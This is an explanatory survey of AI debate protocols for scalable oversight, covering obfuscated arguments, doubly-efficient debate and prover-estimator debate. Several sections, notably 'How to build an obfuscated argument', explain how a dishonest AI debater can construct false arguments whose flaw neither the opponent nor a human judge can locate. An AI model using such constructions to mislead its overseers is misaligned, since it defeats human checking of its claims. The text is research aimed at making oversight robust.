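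## Obfuscated arguments: a flaw both sides know of and neither can find

In the debate about the water pipes, Barnes rejected the conclusion by reasoning about energy, which did not help her find the faulty step because the argument was about pressures and speeds. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know it exists.

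An obfuscated argument is long, and a few wrong steps are enough to invalidate it. Bob can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The judge can't simply reject all such arguments, because some true claims need arguments that are just as long and fragile. A dishonest Bob can claim that one of those contains a flaw he can't find. If the honest debater can't show that Bob would have found a flaw had there been one, the judge can't tell who is right.

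### A number that is not prime

The simplest example involves factoring. Suppose the question is whether 1,051,681 is prime. It is the product of 619 and 1,699, but neither debater knows this. They do know that if an odd number n is prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. This is quick to check, because raising 2 to the power 1,051,680 takes only about 20 squarings. The remainder is 94,016, so the number is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable test of the same kind, in their version of the example.

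Alice claims the number is prime anyway. A number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is about 1,025.5, so she has to rule out only the 1,024 numbers from 2 to 1,025. She says there is no factor from 2 to 513 and none from 514 to 1,025. The number would be prime if both claims were true, so Bob can't fault the reasoning and has to say which claim is false. They keep halving the range he picks, as in the prime-counting debate. After ten rounds they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it divides Alice's number.

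Bob can expose her only by reaching 619. If he guesses every time, he reaches it with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, the same as if he had picked one of the candidates at random. In general, if Alice splits each claim into q parts and the debate lasts d rounds, the argument has qᵈ final claims. If only one of them is false, Bob's chance of reaching it by guessing is 1/qᵈ. Extra checks improve the odds only in proportion to their number, so a hundred random checks on an argument with a million steps will find a single false step about once in 10,000 debates.

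With a number this small, Bob could try all 1,024 candidates. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, which has 617 digits and about 10³⁰⁸ candidates. If Bob could always tell which half contained a factor, he could find one in about 1,024 splits. He would then have a fast way to factor such numbers, and the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody having one. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, because she only has to write "no factor here" each time. Lying is therefore easy and refuting the lie is infeasible, which is the opposite of the hope expressed in the 2018 paper.

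This does not contradict the theorem of Irving and colleagues, because a Bob with unlimited computing power would try every candidate before the debate began. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that Irving and others pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be unachievable. They had hoped that AI debaters would learn concepts that could guide them through arguments too long to write down. But a debater's concepts may let it answer the question quickly without helping it find the flaw in an opponent's argument, just as the primality test does not help in choosing between Alice's intervals.

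### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct an obfuscated argument in formal logic for any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that seems 50% likely to be true, such as that some extremely distant binary digit of π is a 1. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false, so exactly one of her claims is wrong, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Bob would have to compute the digit to know which.

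Alice can then support each claim with two more, using two further digits, B and C. Of the four new claims, exactly one is false.

| Case (25% each) | The one false claim |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B implies A |
| A false, B false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A true, C true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A true, C false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

After 20 rounds of this, there are about a million claims and still only one is false.

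A judge would notice that digits of π have nothing to do with the question, so in a real debate Alice needs subclaims that an honest debater might use. Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing one that is probably true if her answer is right, about 50% likely if it is wrong, and strong enough to support the answer. If Bob attacks the step from the subclaim to the answer, Alice can assume the subclaim while defending that step. As the debate continues, she either ends up defending something true or collects so many false assumptions that she can defend almost anything with them.

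They found they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and published trees of claims for three, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In one tree, the dishonest answer is "It speeds up", which rests on two subquestions that Alice answers with "yes". At the early splits, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than to check every claim. In the ball problem, Bob doubted each part equally. A reader of the post remarked that someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would give the same probabilities.

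There is little evidence that people can reliably produce obfuscated arguments. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, which would have shown whether the flaws were hard for others to find or only for the people who had written the arguments.

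### Why the judge cannot simply reject long arguments

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano also drew two trees for honest arguments. One had about 30 claims, with less than half of the tree filled in. The debaters barely disagreed about the claims at the bottom, where the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%.

With gaps this small, the judge must be very confident for the honest debater to win. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic score, the honest debater scores higher only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect a judge to be this confident. In the honest argument about icebergs, they expected the honest debater to lose if the judge looked at one particular claim. The debater would have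 had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the air.

An obfuscated argument looks much the same. If Alice halves her claim five times and Bob spreads his doubt evenly, he gives each of the 32 final claims a 97% chance of being true. In both cases, Alice says every step is sound and Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks will be correct if Alice is honest, and almost every step will be correct if she isn't.

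Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, Alice has a 50% chance of being honest, and a dishonest Alice gets exactly one step wrong. The judge checks ten steps at random and finds no errors. An honest Alice would always pass this check and a dishonest one would pass it 99% of the time, so the judge's confidence that she is honest rises from 50% to 50.3%.

The rules have to specify who wins when Bob can't point to a mistake. If they give Alice the win, a dishonest Alice succeeds 99% of the time. If Bob can win by saying "there is a flaw somewhere", he has an incentive to say it about sound arguments too, and an honest Alice loses.

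Letting Bob win secures soundness, because the judge no longer accepts false claims based on obfuscated arguments. But it loses completeness, because an honest Alice can no longer win with a true claim if her only argument for it is long and fragile. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a judge who rejects every claim has it. But Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that would teach people anything the AI system knows, and they believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that a judge who lets Bob win would reject.

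Some long arguments are still safe to accept. If a conclusion can be false only when at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, then checking 22 random steps will find an error 90% of the time if the conclusion is false, whether the argument has a thousand steps or a million. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the conclusion were false, which requires the argument to be either short or robust in this way.

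### The same problem in amplification

Removing the opponent does not help, because the difficulty comes from splitting a question into parts that nobody can answer. Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification also relies on splitting questions. In this method, a person answers a hard question by passing subquestions to an AI system, and developers train a new system to imitate the person and the old system working together. With each repetition, the new system does the work of a larger tree of people answering subquestions.

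Suppose someone using this method splits the question about 1,051,681 into 1,024 smaller ones, each asking whether a particular number is a factor. A system that always answers "no" gets 1,023 of them right, an accuracy of 99.9%, but the answer to the main question is wrong. One could check every answer in this small case, but a spot check of a large tree would almost certainly find nothing wrong. Barnes summarized the problem for amplification in a comment under the December 2020 post, saying that one can't always distinguish a bad tree with a wrong answer from a good tree with a right one without unpacking the whole tree.

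### Ways of telling the arguments apart

Because honest and dishonest arguments look alike, Barnes and Christiano searched for features that might distinguish them. An obfuscated argument may not reflect how the debater actually reached the conclusion, but an honest argument may not either, because a debater who relied on intuition or a shortcut that the judge doesn't share has to construct a different argument for the debate. Length and complexity don't separate the two either, as the honest physics trees show.

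The factoring example is easier than most in this respect. An honest debater can present the primality test with a proof that it works, and can argue that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If Alice's opponent can't find a mistake, that is good evidence that there is none, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. So Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate in practice. They worried more about cases where the judge has no sense of how hard a flaw should be to find, and noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

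A reader suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument is of the suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that Bob could always explain his suspicion. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems both ways may feel that an argument from energy will be cleaner than one from forces, but most judges would lack the experience to share that feeling. Barnes told Filan that she might have some sense of this in mechanics but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics.

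The rules that the team had already devised do not solve the problem either. Cross-examination catches Alice if she changes her story, but in the factoring example she can answer "no factor here" every time. Scoring the debaters' probabilities lets Bob express uncertainty about each step. The team also let him make his probabilities depend on Alice's other claims. He can then say that one of two claims must be wrong, without saying which, by giving each a 50% chance of being true but no chance if the other is true. The judge still cannot tell whether to believe him, because a dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities for two true claims.

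### Learning from patterns instead of arguments

Barnes and Christiano also considered that debate might be unsuited to some of an AI system's knowledge. A system may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on millions of training examples. In a debate, the system could defend the rule by claiming that the rule worked well on both the first and second halves of the data, and let the opponent challenge either claim. But an efficient system won't have kept a record of how the rule did on each example, so neither debater would know which half to examine.

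Their proposed alternative was imitative generalization, also called learning the prior. Barnes explained it to Filan using the example of dog photographs. Suppose all the huskies in the labelled photographs are standing in snow. An ordinary AI system might learn to call any dog in snow a husky. With imitative generalization, developers search for a set of written instructions that lets people label the photographs correctly. They also ask people to judge how plausible the instructions are before seeing the results. People who know something about dogs but nothing about breeds would prefer "grey, fluffy and wolf-like" to "standing in snow". People then use the best instructions to label new photographs, and the AI system learns from those labels.

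For physics, the instructions might advise trying an energy argument before a force argument. Developers would test this advice once against past problems, so debaters wouldn't have to argue about its record every time. But a full set of instructions for a powerful system would be far too long for anyone to read, and the developers might need debate or amplification to assess it. The main difficulty is finding a form for this knowledge that people can understand and that is as easy to optimize as a neural network. Barnes told Filan that the team had no version that seemed likely to work.

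### Testing the debater on a problem with a known answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is only pretending to know the answers to her subquestions. In the factoring example, Bob secretly picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a range that contains one of the primes. If the copy says no, Bob reveals that prime and wins.

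A reader objected that the copy could say "I don't know". The post's defenders conceded that this would count against Alice only if Bob's number was as hard to factor as the original, and that they did not know how to state such a condition in a useful general form. The copy must also be unable to recognize Bob's number as a test.

For some problems, Bob can't make a test at all. In proof-of-work puzzles, for example, the task is to find an input for which a scrambling function gives a particular kind of output. Making such a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving it, unlike factoring, where multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product.

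Giving Bob more computing time than Alice would help with many ordinary tasks. If Alice claims to have found the best plan, Bob can search longer and find a better one. In factoring, however, a search usually gives no partial results, so extra time helps little unless Bob has enough to find a factor.

### Writing everything down

Another reader of the 2020 post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge can understand. Bob could then quote any contradiction or unsupported statement he found in Alice's text. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano note that if the developers also have the resources to check every step, they could skip the debate and have an AI model trained to imitate a human checker read the whole text.

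How much this gives up depends on how often experts can put their knowledge into such a text. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer much more often than they can write an argument that establishes it with that confidence. The argument would have to be written in a reasonable time, and a layperson would have to be able to verify every step. An expert's concepts shorten the reasoning, but the expert may trust those concepts because of long experience, which is hard to turn into steps.

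## Doubly-efficient debate: writing out the whole argument and checking one step

If Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob can search every line for a flaw, but the text may be far too long for a person to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023; published at ICML 2024) proposes a protocol in which Alice still writes out the whole argument, but the judge reads only the step that Bob disputes.

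*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers documents such as laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. It gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. He gave himself enormous power by inserting a few key phrases without the laws' sponsors noticing. Experts would have to read every clause to catch such a phrase in a law drafted by an AI system, but an opponent as skilled as Moses could point it out to them.

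### One disputed step

The protocol starts from a program, a fixed list of instructions that both debaters know. The instructions can be in ordinary language, and some may require human judgment. Alice claims the program's answer is "yes", and Bob disputes this.

1. Alice writes out every step of the program's run. Where a step calls for human judgment, she writes what she predicts a person would say.
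2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step, asking a person if it calls for human judgment. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Suppose the search for the meta-analysis on caffeine and learning finds 400 studies. An expert who followed the instructions would have to check all 400 for methodological flaws. Alice instead predicts the expert's verdict on each study and quotes the passages that support it. Suppose she excludes study 212, which contradicts the conclusion she wants, by claiming that it has a clear flaw. Bob points to that step, an expert reads the study and finds no such flaw, and Alice loses.

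Once Alice has dropped study 212, her later calculations may all be correct for the studies she kept, so Bob would lose if he disputed her final average. Instead, he runs the program himself and names the first step where her text differs from his. Everything that step depends on is correct, so the step itself must be wrong. If Alice has been honest, Bob has no wrong step to name. The honest debater therefore always wins, as long as people's answers don't vary.

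Suppose the program takes T steps and its questions to people are at most l bits long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater needs O(T log T) time, or at most some fixed multiple of T log T. The judge needs O(l log T) time and asks at most one human question, however large T is. The factor log T comes mostly from writing addresses, since naming one of a million steps takes 20 bits. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can run quickly.

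The judge can skip most of the text because the protocol allows cross-examination, the rule developed from the human debates about physics. Without it, the judge would have to read the program's whole memory at each halving, which comes to about 20 million bits for a program that runs for a million steps and uses a million bits of memory.

After training, the two AI systems keep debating without people, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects to a step. In the 2018 proposal, the trained system could instead answer on its own.

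### When people disagree

Experts don't all agree on what counts as a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the protocol to an oracle that answers at random, as if each question went to a person drawn from a crowd. If 75% of people would call a study flawed, the oracle returns "flawed" 75% of the time. The program's answer then varies too, so it must be "yes" more than two thirds of the time for a true claim and less than one third of the time for a false one.

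Alice can no longer write down the correct answer to each question, because there isn't one. The debaters build the text one step at a time instead:

1. Alice reports the probability that the next entry is a "yes", given the entries so far.
2. Alice gets a number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
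3. If the result is at most the probability Alice reported, the entry is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
4. Bob may accept the entry or abort the debate.
5. If he aborts, the judge puts the disputed question to many people and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's figure. Bob wins if the two differ by more than a set tolerance, and Alice wins if they don't.
6. If Bob never aborts, the last entry decides the debate.

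The second step stops either debater from choosing the entries. Suppose Alice correctly reports a 75% chance that people would call study 212 flawed. If she could also pick the entry, she could write "flawed" here and "sound" for another study with the same figure, as it suited her. Bob could not object, because both figures would be accurate. With a joint draw, one copy might give 0.62 and the other 0.71. They add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the entry is "flawed". If either copy picks its number at random, the result is random too, even if the other always gives 0.71.

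If Bob aborts when Alice's figure is accurate, the judge's poll will almost certainly confirm it and he will lose, so he does best to wait for a figure that is clearly wrong.

Alice can still shade every figure by a little less than Bob and the judge can detect. Over a long program, many small distortions could add up to a different result. The theorem therefore applies only to programs that small distortions can't change much. A program M is K-Lipschitz at the oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

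|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question),

and this must hold for every input. If K is 2, for example, and the share of people answering "yes" moves by at most one percentage point on each question, the program's chance of saying "yes" moves by less than two points.

In the published version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the average of many yes-or-no answers with their XOR, which depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose 100 people answer, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The expected average moves by at most one percentage point, but the XOR is right only 57% of the time, little better than a coin toss. They argue that a result this sensitive to errors would mean little even if people answered every question. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for a related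 condition, that changing a few human answers should not change the result.

But people often want answers that depend on every step. Suppose a program approves a contract only if reviewers accept all 1,000 clauses. Approval is certain if reviewers always accept every clause, but only 37% likely if the acceptance rate for each clause drops to 99.9%. K is about 1,000 for this program, so the contracts that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use as motivation fit the version without noise much better. The program could reduce K by asking many people about each clause and taking the majority answer, if they largely agree.

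The costs of the two versions are as follows, up to constant factors.

| | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always agree | T log T | l log T | at most 1 |
| People vary | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

For a program with T steps, K is at most about T. The protocol saves human effort only if K² is much smaller than T, so a K close to that upper limit is useless.

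### How many people the judge would have to ask

The table hides the constants, which are large. The proof sets d = 150K (rounded up) and has the judge collect r = 192 d² log 100 answers, where the logarithm is natural. With K = 1, d is 150, and

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The judge needs this many answers because the tolerance is 1/(4d), or one part in 600. If Alice reports 75%, she loses if the poll comes out below 74.83% or above 75.17%. The number of answers needed grows with the square of the precision, so halving the tolerance would quadruple that number.

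The proof sets the tolerance small enough that undetected shading can change the program's chance of outputting "yes" by at most K/d, or 1/150. It treats Alice's shaded figures as the answers of a slightly different crowd, and the K-Lipschitz condition limits how much that difference can affect the result. After allowing for unlucky draws and polls, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40%. To get the right verdict 99% of the time, developers would have to run the debate about 130 times and take the majority verdict.

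The debaters have even more to do, since an honest one draws 192 d² log(100T) simulated human answers at each step. For a program with 1,000 steps and K = 1, that is about 50 million answers per step and 50 billion in all. These take computing time rather than human effort, but they help only if the AI system simulates human opinion accurately. The proof requires honest Alice to be within 1/1,200 of the true share, less than a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much of AI systems, and they leave open whether less accurate simulation would be enough.

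With these constants, the protocol saves no human effort on any program with fewer than 20 million steps. Running the program once with real people takes at most T answers and errs less than a third of the time, while the debate may err 40% of the time. The protocol saves effort only on much longer programs. For a program with a trillion steps, the judge would still need only 19.9 million answers.

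The figure of 20 million people is higher than the proof for noisy debate requires, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose convenient constants rather than the smallest ones. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, reduces r to 3.3 million with no other change to the proof. If the program also gives the right answer 95% of the time instead of two thirds, the proof still works with d = 5K, and r falls to about 3,700. Judging a single disputed step would still take as many people as a large opinion poll, and few technical questions have 3,700 experts who could answer them.

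Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* covers the correctness of the verdicts and counts only questions to the oracle, not other computing time. Its constants differ somewhat from the paper's, and the paper advises readers in doubt to trust the Lean version. The formalization also replaces the joint draw with an outside source of random numbers. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". The Lean check rules out mistakes in the proof, but it can't show that human judgment behaves like the oracle.

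The random oracle models disagreement between people, but mistakes they share still count as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on some questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses the same protocol to study debaters with hidden aims.

### How this avoids obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument works because Bob has to choose between claims that summarize many steps he can't see. In doubly-efficient debate, he sees every step and can check each one. Suppose Alice claims again that 1,051,681 is prime, and the program divides it by every number from 2 to 1,025. She has to write out all 1,024 results, including a false remainder for 619. Bob repeats the divisions and finds the false line, and the judge checks that line with one division.

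For RSA-2048, this program would need about 10³⁰⁸ lines, so Alice can't use it. She could offer to run a primality test instead, which takes about 2,000 squarings. The number fails the test, so she would have to falsify at least one squaring to make it appear to pass, and Bob could find the false one by repeating them. Either way, she can't rely on a computation that neither of them has carried out.

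Debaters often have to devise an argument as well as follow instructions. A researcher might ask only whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice then proposes a plan and a step-by-step justification, and the program checks every step before carrying out the plan. Complexity theorists call such a proposal a witness. If no sound proposal exists, any proposal Alice makes will fail at some step, which Bob can find.

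Even if a sound proposal exists, an honest Alice wins only if she has found it. The theorem assumes she has one and does not count the time needed to find it. The protocol therefore leaves out expert knowledge that nobody can break into steps, which Barnes and Christiano had wanted to keep. It covers the human-judgment version of MA, which they had already named as the limit, but the judge no longer has to read the whole proof. Li and colleagues say the protocol works for bounded debaters but solves a more limited class of problems.

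### Steps people can judge and steps only an AI can judge

Even if there is a sequence of steps that people can judge, it may be much longer than the one the AI system used. For example, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that Alice might need a text as long as the whole training set to justify a rule of thumb learned from it.

The post discusses a theoretical reason for optimism. According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so a version of that reasoning that people can judge should be only polynomially longer than the original. But a polynomial can include a hundredth power, which would turn ten steps into 10¹⁰⁰.

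A natural remedy is to expand only the part in dispute. Suppose Alice's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and justifying each of them to a person would take another 1,000, so the full text would have a million steps. Alice could write out only her own 1,000, let Bob pick one, and expand that one into 1,000 steps that people can judge. Bob then picks one of those for the judge to check. This requires writing 2,000 steps instead of a million, and with four levels of 1,000 steps each, it would require 4,000 instead of a trillion.

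This shortcut brings back obfuscated arguments. To model it, the post adds a second oracle that represents the AI systems' own judgment and can also reply "I don't know". Alice can now fill her first 1,000 steps with claims that neither debater can judge, exactly one of which is false. Bob knows that her conclusion is wrong but not which claim to expand, so he would have to expand all 1,000, producing the million steps they were trying to avoid. The guarantee of doubly-efficient debate therefore depends on writing out the long version in full.

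### How little the judge can read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues study how many bits the judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f as the smallest number ℓ for which some debate lets the honest debater always secure the right verdict while the judge reads at most ℓ bits, counting both the input and what the debaters wrote. The definition doesn't limit how much the debaters write.

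Suppose f has a circuit made of "and" and "or" gates with two inputs each, and Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or to the output gate if Alice has given it the value 1. If he finds neither, he accepts.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, the gate's value and its two inputs, and checks them against the rule for that gate.

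If the output is 0, an honest Alice writes no step that Bob can successfully challenge. If it is 1, she must either write 1 at the output or get some gate wrong. For example, take the circuit "(x and y) or z" with x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, whose output is 1. Alice could reach 0 by writing 0 for "x and y", but Bob would point to that gate, and the judge would see that 1 and 1 cannot give 0.

Naming one gate takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, and the judge then reads three more bits, so the debate query complexity is at most log₂(size) + 3. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, about a million, this is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. The tree descent from the 2018 paper needs one bit per level, or about 1,001 bits if the million gates form 1,000 levels.

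The judge can't do much better. If a judge reads ℓ bits and chooses each one based on the bits already read, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places it could look across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, those places must include all million bits, so the judge needs to read about 20 bits. Random spot checks lower that number by at most about three.

The main theorem is that the functions with a debate query complexity of O(log n), where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by also giving the computer a fixed hint of polynomial length for each input length.

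For the first, we start with an ordinary debate about a PSPACE problem. The judge picks the winner in polynomial time, so a polynomial-size circuit can carry out the judge's procedure. After the debate, Alice writes out every gate of that circuit, and Bob points to an error if there is one. The judge now has to check one gate instead of carrying out the whole procedure, and the logarithm of the circuit's size is O(log n).

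For the second, suppose a judge reads only a·log₂ n bits, for some constant a. Across all possible debates, that judge can look at fewer than nᵃ places, so the debaters can skip any round the judge would never look at. An honest debater imagines a reply to the skipped round and carries on. The judge's method also fits into a table of polynomial length, which serves as the hint. The result is a debate of polynomial length with a fast judge, which can decide only problems in PSPACE/poly.

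Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But under their own bounds, 20 is the minimum for a function that depends on every bit, and the upper bound depends on the size of the circuit. If the judge's procedure needs n³ gates, or 10¹⁸ for this input, the upper bound is 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

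The judge checks very little, but the debaters must still write out the whole computation. At a billion gates per second, Alice would need more than 30 years to write down 10¹⁸ values. For the circuit with a million gates, she and Bob only have to evaluate the circuit, which a laptop can do. For a hard PSPACE problem, they must first play the original debate perfectly, and the model assumes they have unlimited computing power to do so. If Bob's computing power is bounded and he takes a wrong branch, he loses that debate, and checking the judge's work afterwards only confirms that he lost. The theorem therefore does not protect against obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list bounded debaters as an open problem, along with whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

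Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 give the address of a gate and three are used in a check that a pocket calculator could do. To decide whether study 212 has a clear flaw, an expert may have to read the whole paper, which contains hundreds of thousands of bits, and think about it for an hour. If each input bit instead stood for a person's answer to a question fixed in advance, the judge would need at most two such answers, because a gate has only two inputs. But this assumes that people always give the same answer, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how to count human judgments in general.

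## Prover-estimator debate: asking for probabilities in place of the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to recursive debate, but Bob now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator.

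Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the programmer nor a reviewer knows where they are. If Bob had to name a faulty line, he would usually lose. In prover-estimator debate, he can instead assign each part a modest probability of being wrong, and Alice gains only if she can show that one of these probabilities is unreasonable. An honest Alice can prepare by writing many tests. Bob can then doubt any single test, but he still has to admit that the code probably works.

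### One round

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of the June 2025 version and changes some of the rules. A debate now runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims that settle it under a formula both debaters know, such as a majority vote.
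3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. With three subclaims, there are eight combinations.
4. A random draw from Bob's figures marks each subclaim true or false, and the formula turns the marks into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she scores the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she scores the reverse. If she said "about right", she scores nothing.
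5. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's probability for it becomes the figure she attacks in the next round.
6. When the splitting ends, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true, and Alice scores in the same way, with the judge's verdict in place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose he first gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the subclaims then imply 90%. If Alice has said that 20% was too low, she gains 0.7 on average. Bob can avoid this loss only by keeping his probabilities consistent from round to round, and the judge checks them at the end.

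The last subclaim is about a small part of a long proof that nobody has written out. Alice could invent that part to suit the debate, so the protocol gets it from a copy of her that has seen none of the debate, which is a form of cross-examination. In the 2025 post, the judge also had to decide in every round whether Bob's estimates were consistent. The random draw now replaces that check, so a person judges only the last subclaim.

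### One flaw among ten subclaims

Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false. As in the factoring example, both debaters know there is a flaw but can only guess where it is.

Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, and the main claim is certain to be false, which agrees with his first estimate. Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She picks a subclaim, probably a true one, and says that 90% is too low. If the judge ruled on it now, she would gain 0.1.

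If Alice splits the subclaim into ten again, Bob says there is a 90% chance that all ten parts are true and a 10% chance that exactly one is false. He therefore gives each part a 99% chance of being true, and if Alice picks a true part, she gains only 0.01. With q subclaims per split, her gain is at most about 1/q after one split and 1/q² after two.

Alice's average gain is zero, because she reaches a true statement and gains 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100, then reaches the flaw and loses 0.99 in the remaining one. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to pick the subclaims himself and would have lost 99 of the 100 debates.

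### How sturdy an argument has to be

Bob can give the same estimates when Alice is honest. Suppose her main claim depends on ten subclaims, and all of them are true. Bob can again say that exactly one subclaim is false. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice can only show a ten-point error on any one of them. With 1,000 subclaims, the error would be a tenth of a point.

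Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Take the correct answers to the subclaims, and replace them with random answers that may depend on one another in any way, as long as each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such set of random answers,

P(the verdict on the main claim changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

If ρ is 4, for example, errors of one percentage point in the subclaims can shift the main claim by at most four points.

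Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose there are 600 studies and 400 of them, or two thirds, are favourable. At least 100 of the 400 must be wrong before the majority is lost. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 400ε, and the chance that 100 or more are wrong is then at most 400ε/100 = 4ε. (This last step is Markov's inequality. A quantity that can't be negative and averages 4 reaches 100 at most 4% of the time.)

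So ρ is at most 4, and an example shows that it is exactly 4. Suppose Bob picks 100 of the 400 favourable studies at random and says those are wrong. Each of the 400 is then wrong with probability 1/4, but the majority is lost every time, so the change in the verdict is four times the error in each study.

The same calculation gives ρ = s/(s − ½) when a share s of the studies is favourable. ρ is 2 if all of them are favourable, 6 if 60% are, and 11 if 55% are. Li and colleagues give the extreme case of 50 favourable papers out of 99, where one wrong paper would reverse the majority and ρ is 50. If a claim needs every one of its subclaims, ρ equals the number of subclaims.

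### Why the rewards grow

Even with a sturdy argument, Bob's error can shrink by a factor of ρ in every round, so the protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round to compensate. The judge's verdict on the last subclaim has full weight, the round before it has 1/ρ of that weight, and so on back to the opening. There, Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim.

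Suppose Alice truthfully claims that most of nine studies favour a drug. Six of them do, and two of those six would have to be wrong for the claim to fail, so ρ is 6/2 = 3. With one split, the opening has a weight of 1/9, the consistency check 1/3 and the judge's verdict 1. If Bob admits that the claim is true, Alice earns 1/9, or about 0.11.

Now suppose Bob gives the claim only a 20% chance of being true. Alice's average opening reward falls to 0.02. She replies that 20% is too low and lists the nine studies.

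Bob might now give correct figures for them. These imply that the claim is certain to be true, 80 points above his first estimate, so Alice gains 0.8/3, or 0.27. Or he might keep his figures consistent by claiming an 80% chance that two of the six favourable studies, picked at random, are really unfavourable, which gives each of the six a 73% chance of being favourable. Alice picks one and says "too low", the judge reads it and finds it favourable, and she again gains 0.27. Either way, she ends up with 0.29, and Bob would have done better to tell the truth.

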